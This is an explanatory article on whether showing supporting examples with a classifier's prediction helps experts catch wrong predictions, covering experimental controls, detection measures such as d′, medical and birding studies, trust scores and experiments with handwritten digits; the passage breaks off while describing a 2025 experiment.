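# Does showing supporting examples with a model's prediction help experts detect errors?

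## What the expert is shown, and how error detection is measured

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes. Classifiers can be used to identify the species of a bird in a photograph, whether a skin lesion is melanoma or a harmless mole, or whether a molecule is mutagenic. Most classifiers today are built by machine learning. Developers collect cases whose classes they already know, called the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit most of them. The finished program, called the model, is sometimes wrong on new cases. Where mistakes would be serious, a person checks each prediction before anyone acts on it.

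A label shown on its own is hard to check because a wrong label looks the same as a right one. Researchers in explainable AI, which develops ways to make a model's output understandable to people, have therefore tried showing evidence with the label. One kind of evidence is a supporting example, which is a past case, or part of one, shown next to the prediction. Whether supporting examples help experts notice wrong predictions has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on how the experimenter defines help.

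### One photograph, three neighbours

A birder uploads a photograph of a small olive-green bird, and the classifier returns "Orange-crowned Warbler". Below this label, the screen shows three training photographs, each with its recorded species. The bird is actually a Tennessee Warbler, and the birder has to work out that the prediction is wrong.

The uploaded photograph is the query case. The three photographs below it are neighbouring cases, meaning stored cases that a distance measure ranks as close to the query. The model turns every image into a long list of numbers, its feature vector, and a common way to compare two such lists $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity,

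$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The program computes this value for every training image and displays the top three. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, built their displays for an experiment with birders this way, and the confusion of these two warblers comes from their material.

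Closeness is measured using the numbers the model computes for each photograph, and an ornithologist might have picked other photographs. The search can cover the whole training set or only the predicted species. Searching the whole set may place three Tennessee Warblers beneath the label "Orange-crowned Warbler", as happened in that experiment's material. Searching only the predicted species would return three Orange-crowned Warblers there, whatever species the bird actually is.

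A display can also show less than a whole photograph. A fragment is a part of a case that serves as evidence, such as the patch of plumage under the tail, shown next to the matching patch from one of the neighbours. A structural feature is a named property linked to the prediction, such as "yellow under the tail". This feature is useful here because Orange-crowned Warblers are yellow under the tail and Tennessee Warblers are white, so a birder who knows the difference can look at the query photograph and reject the label.

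The same terms apply in chemistry. When the classifier labels a molecule mutagenic, the neighbouring cases are similar compounds with their laboratory results, and a fragment is a piece of the molecule also found in a compound that tested positive. The structural feature might be an aromatic nitro group, which chemists have long associated with mutations.

### Two ways to run the study, and three controls

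In a one-stage study, the birder sees the photograph, the prediction and the examples together and gives one answer. In a two-stage study, the birder first names the bird unaided, then sees the prediction with its examples and answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed a model's advice when they should and rejected it when they should. Twenty used two or more stages and four used one (some papers report both). Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, mostly laypeople and crowd workers, so the field's standard methods were developed mostly with people who were not experts at the task.

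A two-stage experiment is useful because a final answer alone is ambiguous. A birder who ends on "Tennessee Warbler" may have recognized that the prediction was wrong or never seriously considered it, and only the first answer helps distinguish these cases. However, committing to an answer before seeing the prediction changes the task. Designers use this same step to reduce overreliance, the acceptance of wrong predictions. It is a form of "cognitive forcing", one of the few interventions that Raees and Papangelis list as helpful. A two-stage experiment may therefore find more error detection than the same screen would produce in a workplace where the prediction is visible from the start.

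The choice of control condition matters at least as much. In a no-model control, people name the bird without seeing a prediction. Suppose they get 60% right alone and 80% with the prediction and examples. The 20-point gain is the joint effect of the prediction and the examples, and the prediction could account for all of it.

A prediction-only control removes that problem. One group sees only the prediction, "Orange-crowned Warbler", while another also sees three photographs, so the difference between the groups is the effect of adding the examples.

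Comparing people who see the examples with people who see only the prediction doesn't show why the examples had an effect. Three extra pictures slow people down and make the label look better supported, whatever the pictures show. A random-example control replaces the neighbours with three random photographs from the training data. If people do equally well with those, the neighbours' similarity to the query contributed nothing. The test is narrower if the random photographs all come from the predicted species, because people still learn what Orange-crowned Warblers look like and lose only the match with this particular bird.

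Some medical studies include a prediction-only control, but they test explanations other than past cases. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, found that dermatologists were more accurate with a model that gave explanations than with the plain model on the same task. An earlier experiment by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, made the same comparison and found an increase in accuracy too small to be statistically significant. Its clinicians used the plain model in the second phase and the model with explanations in the third, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of explanations from any benefit of practice.

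### Detection, false alarms and d′

Each prediction is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. Two rates describe the result:

$$H=\frac{\text{wrong predictions rejected}}{\text{all wrong predictions}},\qquad F=\frac{\text{right predictions rejected}}{\text{all right predictions}}.$$

$H$ is the detection rate, $1-H$ is the rate of overreliance, and $F$ is the false-rejection rate. Neither $H$ nor $F$ means much alone, since a person who rejects every prediction has a detection rate of 100%.

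Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people perceive a signal from how willing they are to report one, combines the two. Imagine that every prediction leaves the birder with some degree of suspicion. Wrong predictions cause more suspicion on average than right ones, but the two bell curves overlap, and the birder rejects whenever suspicion passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their common spread:

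$$d'=z(H)-z(F).$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. A d′ of zero means people reject right and wrong predictions equally often. A separate measure, $c=-\tfrac12[z(H)+z(F)]$, describes the threshold for rejecting. People with a higher $c$ need to be more suspicious before they reject a prediction.

These numbers can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. The model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and each case has only two possible answers, so an expert who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer.

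| | Prediction only | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Accuracy of final answers | 72% | 82% |
| Detection rate $H$ | 60% | 30% |
| False-rejection rate $F$ | 25% | 5% |
| d′ | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Threshold $c$ | 0.21 | 1.08 |

Accuracy rises by ten points with the examples, so more final answers are right. But accuracy in this setting mostly rewards agreement with the model, since a person who accepted every prediction without looking would score 80%. The rise in accuracy is therefore not enough by itself to call the examples a success.

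Meanwhile, the detection rate has halved. Experts accept 8 wrong predictions when they see only the prediction, and 14 when they also see examples. The share of errors among accepted predictions rises slightly, from 8 out of 68 to 14 out of 90.

The rise in sensitivity (d′) is also real, but it is the result most likely to be misread as "people catch more errors". The examples carry useful information, and people who see them separate right from wrong predictions a little better. But they also become much readier to accept predictions, and nearly all of the information goes toward accepting more. They falsely reject only 5% of the right predictions, down from a quarter, and their detection of wrong predictions falls from 60% to 30%. With the old sensitivity and the new false-rejection rate, they would have caught only about 24%. Had they gone on rejecting a quarter of the right predictions,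 the better sensitivity would have raised detection from 60% to about 67%.

The examples prevent 16 needless rejections but let through 6 more errors, so they help overall only if a missed error is less than about 2.7 times as harmful as a needless rejection. In most settings that employ an expert reviewer, a missed error is probably more harmful than that.

(d′ has limits of its own. The formula assumes that both curves have the same spread, and it breaks down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which happens easily with a handful of wrong predictions per person.)

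A milder version of this pattern appears in real data. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received a model's advice in one of two forms, with or without a written explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points for one form and 3.8 for the other. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it correctly in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice also didn't differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the overall gain is not evidence of better error detection.

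### How many of the predictions are wrong

Accuracy depends on the share of predictions that are wrong as well as on the people. If half of the predictions in the invented example were wrong and every rate stayed the same, accuracy would be 67.5% with the prediction only and 62.5% with examples. Examples would then appear to lower accuracy, even though the people and the display had not changed. Accuracy is higher with examples when fewer than 40% of the predictions are wrong, and higher with the prediction only when more than 40% are.

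Experimenters often choose that share for convenience. In the bird study by Morrison and colleagues, 255 of the 1,864 test images left after filtering had wrong predictions, just under 14%, but every participant saw twelve predictions, six of them wrong. The higher share is useful because at the natural rate a participant would see only one or two errors, too few for a useful estimate. It doesn't distort $H$ and $F$ as long as the paper reports them separately and participants behave as they would at the natural rate. The second condition is doubtful, because someone who notices that the model is wrong half the time will probably start to reject more predictions.

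At the other extreme, suppose 20 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, which is closer to what a reviewer of a good model faces. At the prediction-only group's rates, people reject 257 predictions, of which only 12 are wrong. With examples, they reject 55, of which 6 are wrong. A reviewer in that position would understandably welcome anything that let them accept more predictions, and wouldn't notice the errors they missed.

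### RSR and RAIR

Two-stage studies allow a finer count, because the first answer shows what the person believed before the prediction arrived. First answer, prediction and final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. A pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 uses the patterns in which exactly one of the person and the model was right at the start. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right and the model wrong, and relative AI reliance (RAIR) the reverse:

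$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{person first right, model wrong, final answer right}}{\text{person first right, model wrong}}$$

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{person first wrong, model right, final answer right}}{\text{person first wrong, model right}}$$

If the bird is a Tennessee Warbler, a birder who identifies it correctly and keeps that answer after seeing a wrong prediction adds to relative self-reliance (RSR). A birder who first answers "Nashville Warbler" and then switches to the correct prediction adds to relative AI reliance (RAIR). Raees and Papangelis found RAIR in ten of their 22 studies and RSR in nine.

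RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions, so reporting only RAIR can make examples look helpful even when they lower RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was higher with examples than with only feature-based explanations, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation, by 1.0 to 24.6% (95% confidence interval).

RSR is the more relevant of the two measures for error detection, but neither counts cases where the person and the model both start out wrong. Those cases also contain wrong predictions that nobody has caught yet.

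### Conflicts and confirmations in medicine

A 2024 comment by Rosenbacke, Åsa Melhus and David Stuckler, reprinted in Rosenbacke's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), names three such errors in medicine. In a false confirmation error, the doctor and the model agree and both are wrong. In a false conflict error, the doctor is right but switches to the model's wrong answer. In a true conflict error, the doctor is wrong and overrides a model that is right. "True" and "false" describe whether the model is right, and "conflict" and "confirmation" describe whether it agrees with the doctor's first diagnosis.

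The comment reanalysed the melanoma data of Chanda and colleagues. In their reply, three members of that team, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), added a fourth error, the true confirmation error, in which the doctor and the model are both right but the doctor switches anyway. They also argued that errors mean little without the matching correct cases, and published counts for all eight patterns. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study with lung-cancer specialists, has since adopted the full scheme. The counts below cover 109 clinicians, who diagnosed the lesions first alone and later with the model and its explanations.

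| First diagnosis and model | Cases | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (true confirmation) | 853 | 795 | 58 |
| Doctor wrong, model right (true conflict) | 359 | 199 | 160 |
| Doctor right, model wrong (false conflict) | 146 | 82 | 64 |
| Both wrong (false confirmation) | 150 | 19 | 131 |

RSR is 82 out of 146 (56%), and RAIR is 199 out of 359 (55%). The detection rate is far lower than the RSR. The model was wrong in 296 cases, and the doctors ended with the right diagnosis in 101 of them (34%). Half of the wrong predictions matched the doctor's initial diagnosis, and doctors rarely changed their diagnosis in those cases.

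The same counts can be used to compare the doctors' error detection before and after they saw the model's output, because with two possible diagnoses an unaided answer either matches the model's or contradicts it. Beforehand, their diagnoses contradicted 49% of the model's wrong predictions and 30% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.52. Afterwards, they contradicted 34% and 18%, which gives a d′ of about 0.51. Their accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. The calculation is rough because it pools 109 doctors of unequal skill, but it looks very much as if they deferred more to a model that was right more often than they were, and became no better at telling when it was wrong.

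That comparison measures the combined effect of the model and its explanations. The right baseline for the explanations alone is the prediction-only phase, in which Wies and colleagues report 170 true conflict errors, against 160 with explanations. This reduction of ten cases out of 359 is small, and it concerns people who doubted a correct prediction too much.

Some of the switching has nothing to do with the advice, because readings of the same lesion were at least two weeks apart and people are not perfectly consistent. Even when the model agreed with them, doctors changed their diagnosis in 77 of 1,003 cases, nearly 8%. They changed it in 44% of false conflicts, where the model contradicted a correct diagnosis, so the wrong predictions did influence them. Fifteen doctors who matched or beat the model's accuracy when working alone made 26 wrong diagnoses out of 205 unaided and 38 with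 the explained model. This suggests that expertise may not protect against bad advice, but each doctor contributed only about 14 lesions, and people selected for a high score on 14 items will tend to score lower the next time regardless of what they are shown.

The two groups also wrongly treat the doctors' errors as independent of the model's. Without case-level data, Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler estimated the rate of false confirmation, where doctor and model both start out wrong, by multiplying the model's error rate by the doctors', 19.6% times 33.8%, and got 6.6%. The actual rate is 9.9%. Wies and colleagues call the correctness of doctor and model independent because the doctors made their first diagnosis without advice. That rules out the model influencing the doctors, but a lesion can be difficult for both. The doctors' first diagnosis was wrong in 51% of the cases that the model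 got wrong and in 30% of the others, so they were more likely to start out wrong in the cases where they needed to catch the model's error.

Writers on medical ethics disagree about how hard it is to catch a wrong diagnosis when the model agrees with it. Kempt and Nagel proposed that a doctor who uses AI for a second opinion need do nothing further when it confirms the diagnosis. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI second opinion*, think this is dangerous. They rely on a small experiment in which eleven physicians assessed ten children who possibly had recurrent ear infections, with a model set to be wrong in 40% of cases. The physicians all committed to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. In 22% of all diagnoses, the physician was wrong and the model agreed. Adding explanations led the physicians to question their diagnosis in one of 48 such cases. Committing first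 therefore does not seem to help when the model agrees with a wrong diagnosis.

### Why ratings are no substitute

Many studies ask people how helpful an explanation was or how much they trust the system. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, sorted 97 user studies by what they measured and listed 31 under trust and about 20 under the joint performance of person and model. Their trust category includes questionnaires and observed behaviour, such as how often people agree with the model. In the invented example, agreement rises from 68 cases to 90 while error detection halves.

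A more basic weakness of ratings is that they record one impression of the whole display, from someone who does not know which predictions were wrong. Missing an error feels the same as correctly accepting a prediction, so if three persuasive photographs helped to cause the miss, the person may well remember them as useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-rated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. The ratings therefore account for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed advice, a measure that includes following wrong advice.

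Experts can become more confident even as their accuracy falls. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after reading output that the experimenters had made up and attributed to an AI. When that output was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7.

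## Theory: when an example can expose an error and when it hides one

Supporting examples can help an expert catch wrong predictions only if the examples shown with wrong predictions tend to look different from those shown with right ones. That depends largely on how the program chooses the examples, and two programs with the same model and training data can choose very different ones.

### Three ways to choose the neighbours

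Most image classifiers are neural networks, which process a photograph in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The feature vector is usually the list from a layer near the end. The program computes and stores it for every training photograph in advance. For a new query it then computes one more vector, measures the distance to each stored one and returns the closest cases. Besides cosine similarity, a common choice is the Euclidean distance

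$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2},$$

which shrinks as the two vectors get closer.

The choice of vector strongly affects which examples count as nearest. In *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors*, Bilgin and Gunestas (2021) looked for the neighbours of a cat photograph in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. The three nearest images were a deer and two birds when they compared raw pixels, but two cats and a deer when they compared vectors from inside their network. Pixel distance depends heavily on where an object sits in the frame, so two pictures of the same animal can be far apart.

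Consider again the Tennessee Warbler that the classifier labels "Orange-crowned Warbler", and suppose that the closest training photographs lie at these invented distances:

| Photograph | Recorded species | Distance from the query |
|---|---|---|
| A | Tennessee Warbler | 2.0 |
| B | Tennessee Warbler | 2.3 |
| C | Orange-crowned Warbler | 2.6 |
| D | Nashville Warbler | 3.4 |
| E | Orange-crowned Warbler | 3.5 |
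| F | Orange-crowned Warbler | 4.1 |

A search over all species returns A, B and C, and two of the three labels contradict the prediction. (The network can still predict "Orange-crowned Warbler" because its last layer separates the species with a boundary learned from all the training data, and the query may fall just on the wrong side.) A search within the predicted species returns C, E and F, whose labels necessarily match the prediction.

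The program can also return the nearest photograph from each plausible species, such as the three to which the model assigns the highest probabilities. That gives C, A and D. Counting labels is pointless here, since the screen always shows one of each. But the birder can now compare the query with a Tennessee Warbler and judge which of three birds it resembles most. That is easier than judging whether the query resembles Orange-crowned Warblers closely enough, which is the task when the screen shows only that species. A weakness of this display is that the true species may not be among those shown. Experimenters have tried displays with several classes on lay participants.

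### What a disagreeing label is worth

Suppose that one prediction in ten is wrong. Suppose also that when the program searches all classes, most neighbours carry a different label from the prediction in 60% of the wrong cases and in 10% of the right ones. These rates are invented too, but they make it possible to work out what the labels are worth. Out of 1,000 predictions:

| | Most neighbours disagree | Most neighbours agree | All |
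|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right predictions | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Share that is wrong | 40% | 4.7% | 10% |

The 40% comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{disagree})=\frac{0.1\times 0.6}{0.1\times 0.6+0.9\times 0.1}=0.4.$$

Disagreement therefore quadruples the chance that the prediction is wrong, but the prediction is still more likely right than wrong. An expert who rejected all 150 of these predictions would throw out 90 right ones to catch 60 errors, and at best 870 final answers would be right, against 900 for someone who accepted everything. The warning improves accuracy only if the expert then looks harder at those 150 cases and gets more than 60% of them right. Checking them is still a good use of an expert's time, because these 15% of the cases contain 60% of the errors.

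The value of the warning also depends on how accurate the model is. If only 2% of its predictions are wrong, a warning with the same two rates raises the chance of error to just 11%, so nearly nine in ten warnings are false alarms.

For the other 40 errors, the neighbours support the wrong prediction. An expert who treats agreement as proof will miss all 40, and may be more confident in those predictions than they would be without examples.

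When the program searches only the predicted class, all the neighbours' labels match the prediction, whether it is right or wrong. The labels then carry no information about errors, and the chance of error stays at 10%. But the screen looks the same as when a search over all classes returns three agreeing labels. An expert who doesn't know which search the program ran may therefore take the risk of error to be 4.7% when it is 10%.

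When a display shows only examples from the predicted class, viewers can detect an error only from the content of those examples. Suppose an experienced birder notices a clear mismatch between the query and the examples in 50% of wrong cases and 10% of right ones. By the same formula, a mismatch raises the chance of error to 36%, almost as much as a disagreeing label would. A beginner who notices mismatches equally often in both kinds of case learns nothing from them. Detection therefore depends entirely on the viewer's own knowledge, which is one reason to expect different results from experts and lay people.

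### The same warning as a number

A program can compare the distances itself, without anyone looking at a picture. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a measure they call the trust score:

$$\xi(h,x)=\frac{d\big(x,\hat H_{\tilde h(x)}\big)}{d\big(x,\hat H_{h(x)}\big)}.$$

$x$ is the query case, $h(x)$ is the class that the classifier $h$ predicts, and $\tilde h(x)$ is the closest other class. $\hat H_\ell$ is the set of training cases of class $\ell$, and the distance to a set is the distance to its nearest member. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one. For the warbler, the nearest Tennessee is at distance 2.0 and the nearest Orange-crowned at 2.6, so the score is about 0.77 and the prediction looks suspect.

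Before measuring, the method discards a fixed fraction of each class, choosing the cases with the fewest close neighbours in that class. These may be outliers or mistakes in the records. If photograph C is really a Tennessee Warbler mislabelled as an Orange-crowned Warbler, it probably lies far from the others in that class, and the filter removes it. The nearest remaining Orange-crowned Warbler is then E, at 3.5, and the score falls to 0.57. A display of raw neighbours has no such filter, so it would show photograph C with the wrong label.

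On five small benchmark datasets, Jiang and colleagues found that low trust scores identified wrong predictions more precisely than the classifier's confidence did. For neural networks on larger image collections, the score added little or nothing, and they describe the result on one collection with 100 classes as essentially negative. The advantage over confidence also shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy. If the distances used in the trust score add hardly any information to the classifier's confidence, showing an expert similar images and their labels may add little to showing the confidence as a percentage.

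They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. But where two classes overlap, even the best possible classifier is often wrong, so a prediction with a high score can be wrong too. A later method, *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), combines several nearest neighbours from every class with the classifier's output, on the grounds that both contain information about whether to trust a prediction.

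### Cases near the boundary

Researchers in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by retrieving old ones, have argued that the closest case is often not the best one to show, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. Donal Doyle, in the doctoral thesis *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, argues that the better case usually lies between the query and the decision boundary, the line that separates one class from another.

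Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, illustrate the idea with two friends in a bar. One uses a past case to support telling the other that she is over the legal limit for driving. A case where someone drank the same amount and was over the limit would be fairly convincing. A case where someone of the same sex and weight had eaten the same meal, drunk less and still been over the limit would be more convincing, because then surely she is over it too. Logicians call this an *a fortiori* argument.

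To find a boundary case, the simplest version of their program first finds the nearest miss, the stored case from the other class that is most similar to the query. It then returns the case from the predicted class that is most similar to that nearest miss. Cummins and Bridge report an earlier experiment by Doyle and colleagues in which an expert preferred the boundary case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

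In some fields a boundary case comes close to a proof. If drinking more never lowers anyone's blood alcohol, and one person was over the limit, then a second person who drank more must be over it too, provided the two match in everything else that matters. The expert can check this argument one attribute at a time. It fails when something that matters is missing from the records, when the attributes point in different directions, or when the stored outcome is wrong. Wrong outcomes are a particular danger because, as Cummins and Bridge point out, cases with faulty records tend to lie near the boundary, where the program searches for examples.

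The preference results are little evidence of whether examples expose or hide errors. Cummins and Bridge state that their aim is to convince the user that the system is right. In their test, 30 staff and students chose the more convincing case from pairs of past cases, and every prediction they saw was correct. A method whose cases people prefer in this test might also make wrong predictions more convincing.

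*Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, 2008) shows sample output from a working system that advised emergency doctors whether to admit infants with bronchiolitis, a viral lung infection. The system recommended admission and, as evidence, showed an infant who was older and had responded better to treatment, yet had still been admitted. As a partial safeguard, it also listed features that weakened the comparison, such as the new patient's higher initial blood oxygen and less laboured breathing. A doctor who doubts the recommendation can start with that list. The list also needs checking, because it mentions a lower heart rate although the table above it gives both infants the same rate, 129. The treating doctors and two specialist reviewers agreed poorly on how useful these past cases were.

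Boundary cases are much harder to use with photographs. Everyone accepts that a second drink makes a person drunker, but there is no comparable scale for ordering photographs from Tennessee to Orange-crowned Warbler. The Orange-crowned Warbler closest to the boundary is the one that looks most like a Tennessee, so a birder who sees it next to a Tennessee mislabeled as Orange-crowned will probably find the wrong label more plausible.

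When the vote among neighbours is close, Cummins and Bridge suggest showing a case for each competing outcome, and they warn that hiding the uncertainty could be dangerous in some fields. Showing these competing cases looks like the more useful part of their proposal for detecting errors.

### Does an example let the expert verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general account of why explanations often fail to improve decisions.

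1. An explanation should help a person and a model together do better than either would alone. For that, the person has to accept the right predictions and reject the wrong ones.
2. A person who can't check a prediction can only trust it blindly or solve the problem unaided, and neither policy beats the better of the two partners.
3. An explanation therefore helps only if it makes checking the answer cheaper than working it out from scratch.
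4. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which usually doesn't settle whether the answer is right.

They conclude that explanations will rarely help in the tasks researchers usually study. Their example of a useful explanation is a path drawn through a maze. Finding a way out is slow, but anyone can follow the drawn path to check whether it crosses a wall.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and Fok and Weld give two reasons for it. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason, and then the explanation makes the error look sound. It can also be right for a bad reason, and then the explanation may lead the person to reject a correct answer. Both happen with examples. A misidentified warbler may have a neighbour that looks just like it, and a correctly identified one may have neighbours in odd poses or bad light.

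As evidence, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 comparisons from published studies. They classify the explanation as allowing verification in five, and in all five the person and model together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw just the prediction and a confidence score. This striking pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allow verification, when the results were already in print. The five successes also all come from mazes and question answering, so the type of task may explain them as well as the type of explanation does. Only two of the 29 comparisons involve nearest neighbours or typical cases, and they classify both as not allowing verification.

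That seems too strict as a general rule about examples. A birder who knows about the yellow under an Orange-crowned Warbler's tail, or learns about it from the examples, can quickly check the query photograph. If a chemist's query molecule is already in the database with a laboratory result, the chemist can use that result instead of a prediction. At the other extreme, whether a defendant reoffends depends partly on events after the decision, and similar past defendants can show only how often people like this one reoffended. An example lets an expert verify a prediction to the extent that the property deciding the class is visible in the case and the expert knows to look for it. Fok and Weld would probably accept this, since they describe verification as a matter of degree and say that the person needs enough knowledge of the task.

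One of Fok and Weld's variations on the maze is relevant to choosing examples. Suppose a maze has three exits, and the question is which exit has the shortest path. The model picks one and draws the path to it, which doesn't help much because the person still has to find the other two paths. Fok and Weld conjecture, but do not test, that drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits would help. Showing examples of only the predicted species is like drawing the single path, and showing one neighbour from each plausible species is like drawing all three. The comparison is imperfect because telling three warblers apart takes more skill than measuring three paths.

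Disagreeing labels don't fit the argument so well. They don't verify anything, because the prediction is still probably right, and they don't make any single case easier to check. But they do help the expert choose which cases to spend time on, which can benefit someone who has to review hundreds of predictions even when each check is as slow as before. Outperforming both the person and the model is also a stricter standard than improving error detection, because an expert can catch more errors with examples than without them and still do worse overall than the model alone.

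### Neighbours that share the model's mistake

A more specific objection is that the program searches for neighbours using the same kind of vector from which the network computes its prediction. If the network never learned to detect the colour under the tail, it gives Tennessee and Orange-crowned Warblers nearly the same vector when the rest of their plumage is alike. A Tennessee Warbler that it mistakes for an Orange-crowned will then tend to have Orange-crowned neighbours, which will support the wrong prediction instead of exposing it.

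In the invented example, suppose that for this reason a majority of the neighbours disagrees with only 20% of the wrong predictions instead of 60%. Disagreement then raises the chance of error from 10% to 18%, not to 40%. Agreement lowers it only to 9%, although three agreeing photographs look as convincing as before.

One remedy is to measure distance in some other way. Jiang and colleagues note that their score works with any representation of the data, including the raw inputs, and designers who show analysts past fraud alerts must also choose which representation to use. But a separate measure can't remove errors that come from the case itself rather than from the model. Bilgin and Gunestas trained a small network to identify three species of iris using four measurements of each flower, and it got two of 50 test flowers wrong. They searched for neighbours using the measurements, not the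 network's inner layers, but most of the eleven nearest neighbours of the two flowers still belonged to a different species from the true one. One of the two was a *versicolor* close to the boundary with *virginica*. It resembled the wrong species, so those neighbours' labels almost certainly supported the mistake.

The usual reply to the objection is that the expert can notice features the network ignores. A network that ignores the colour under the tail may retrieve three Orange-crowned Warblers for a query bird that is white there, but a birder can see in the photographs that all three are yellow. This works when the expert knows something that the network failed to learn. It doesn't work for the iris, where the misleading resemblance is real.

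Examples chosen for their closeness to the query can also hide a mismatch that the expert would otherwise see. A search within the predicted species picks the members that look most like the query, and when the prediction is wrong, these may be the least typical members. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried to correct for this with handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Their program builds a typical image of each digit by taking the median of every pixel. It then shows the training images that best match this typical image in the regions that matter most for recognizing the digit. On 50 right and 50 wrong predictions, the images it chose were on average further from the query than ordinary neighbours (6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the typical image (4.14 against 5.55).

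Showing typical members of the predicted class should make an odd-looking digit stand out more if the network has misread it. But odd-looking digits that the network has read correctly will stand out too, so this method could raise the false-rejection rate.

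## Experiments with lay participants shown whole cases

Lay people are experts at reading handwritten numbers, so researchers at University College Dublin could test supporting examples on people recruited online. They first used familiar digits and later used digits the participants had never learned.

### Digits that people can read and digits that they can't

In a series of studies that Eoin Kenny and colleagues published in 2021, a neural network read digits from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten images. Some participants saw a digit and the network's reading of it, while others also saw similar digits from the training data. Both groups rated how correct the reading was. According to Ford and Keane's (2022) summary in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, seeing examples led people to rate the network's misreadings as more correct but didn't change their ratings of correct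 readings.

This is a prediction-only control, and the effect goes in the wrong direction, though it is mild because participants with examples still recognized the misreadings as wrong. The examples probably made the mistakes look understandable. Someone who sees a 7 that the network took for a 1, next to three 1s with a similar slant, may judge the mistake less harshly while still knowing that the digit is a 7. A correctness scale can't distinguish that leniency from real doubt about the digit.

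Ford and Keane then ran their own experiment on people who lack this knowledge. They showed 96 native English speakers two sets of digits, one from MNIST and one in Kannada script. Before each set, participants saw a typical image of every digit with its name. They then judged 21 readings, each shown with its three nearest neighbours. Nine of the readings were wrong.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
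|---|---|---|
| Right readings judged right | 1,140 of 1,144 | 988 of 1,097 |
| Wrong readings judged wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of wrong readings (5 = surely correct) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Rated helpfulness of the examples, wrong readings (out of 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds spent on each wrong reading | 15.38 | 15.43 |

The first two rows leave out ratings at the midpoint of the scale. Pooled over all participants, the remaining judgements give a d′ of roughly 3.4 for the familiar digits and 1.1 for the Kannada ones. People could therefore tell right readings from wrong ones in a script they didn't know, presumably by comparing shapes, but they missed more than half of the errors.

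Participants also spent no longer on the wrong Kannada readings than on the wrong familiar ones. Ford and Keane suspect that people needed more time on the Kannada readings but didn't take it. People rated the examples about as helpful for the Kannada errors, most of which they missed, as for the familiar errors, most of which they caught.

Ford and Keane conclude that examples did not improve people's ability to identify errors in the unfamiliar script. The experiment can't establish this, because every participant saw examples with every digit. What it does establish is that three neighbours and a typical image of each class are a poor substitute for knowing the material. (The two sets also differ in more than familiarity. Ford and Keane matched the images with a measure of structural similarity, but some Kannada digits may simply be easier to confuse.)

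In 2025, Ford and Keane tested whether a better choice of examples would help. Ninety-eight people judged 36 readings of Kannada digits, half of them wrong. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, and the other saw examples from the feature-guided method, which tends to select typical members of the predicted class. Both methods took examples only from the predicted class, so people had to notice a mismatch in the shapes.

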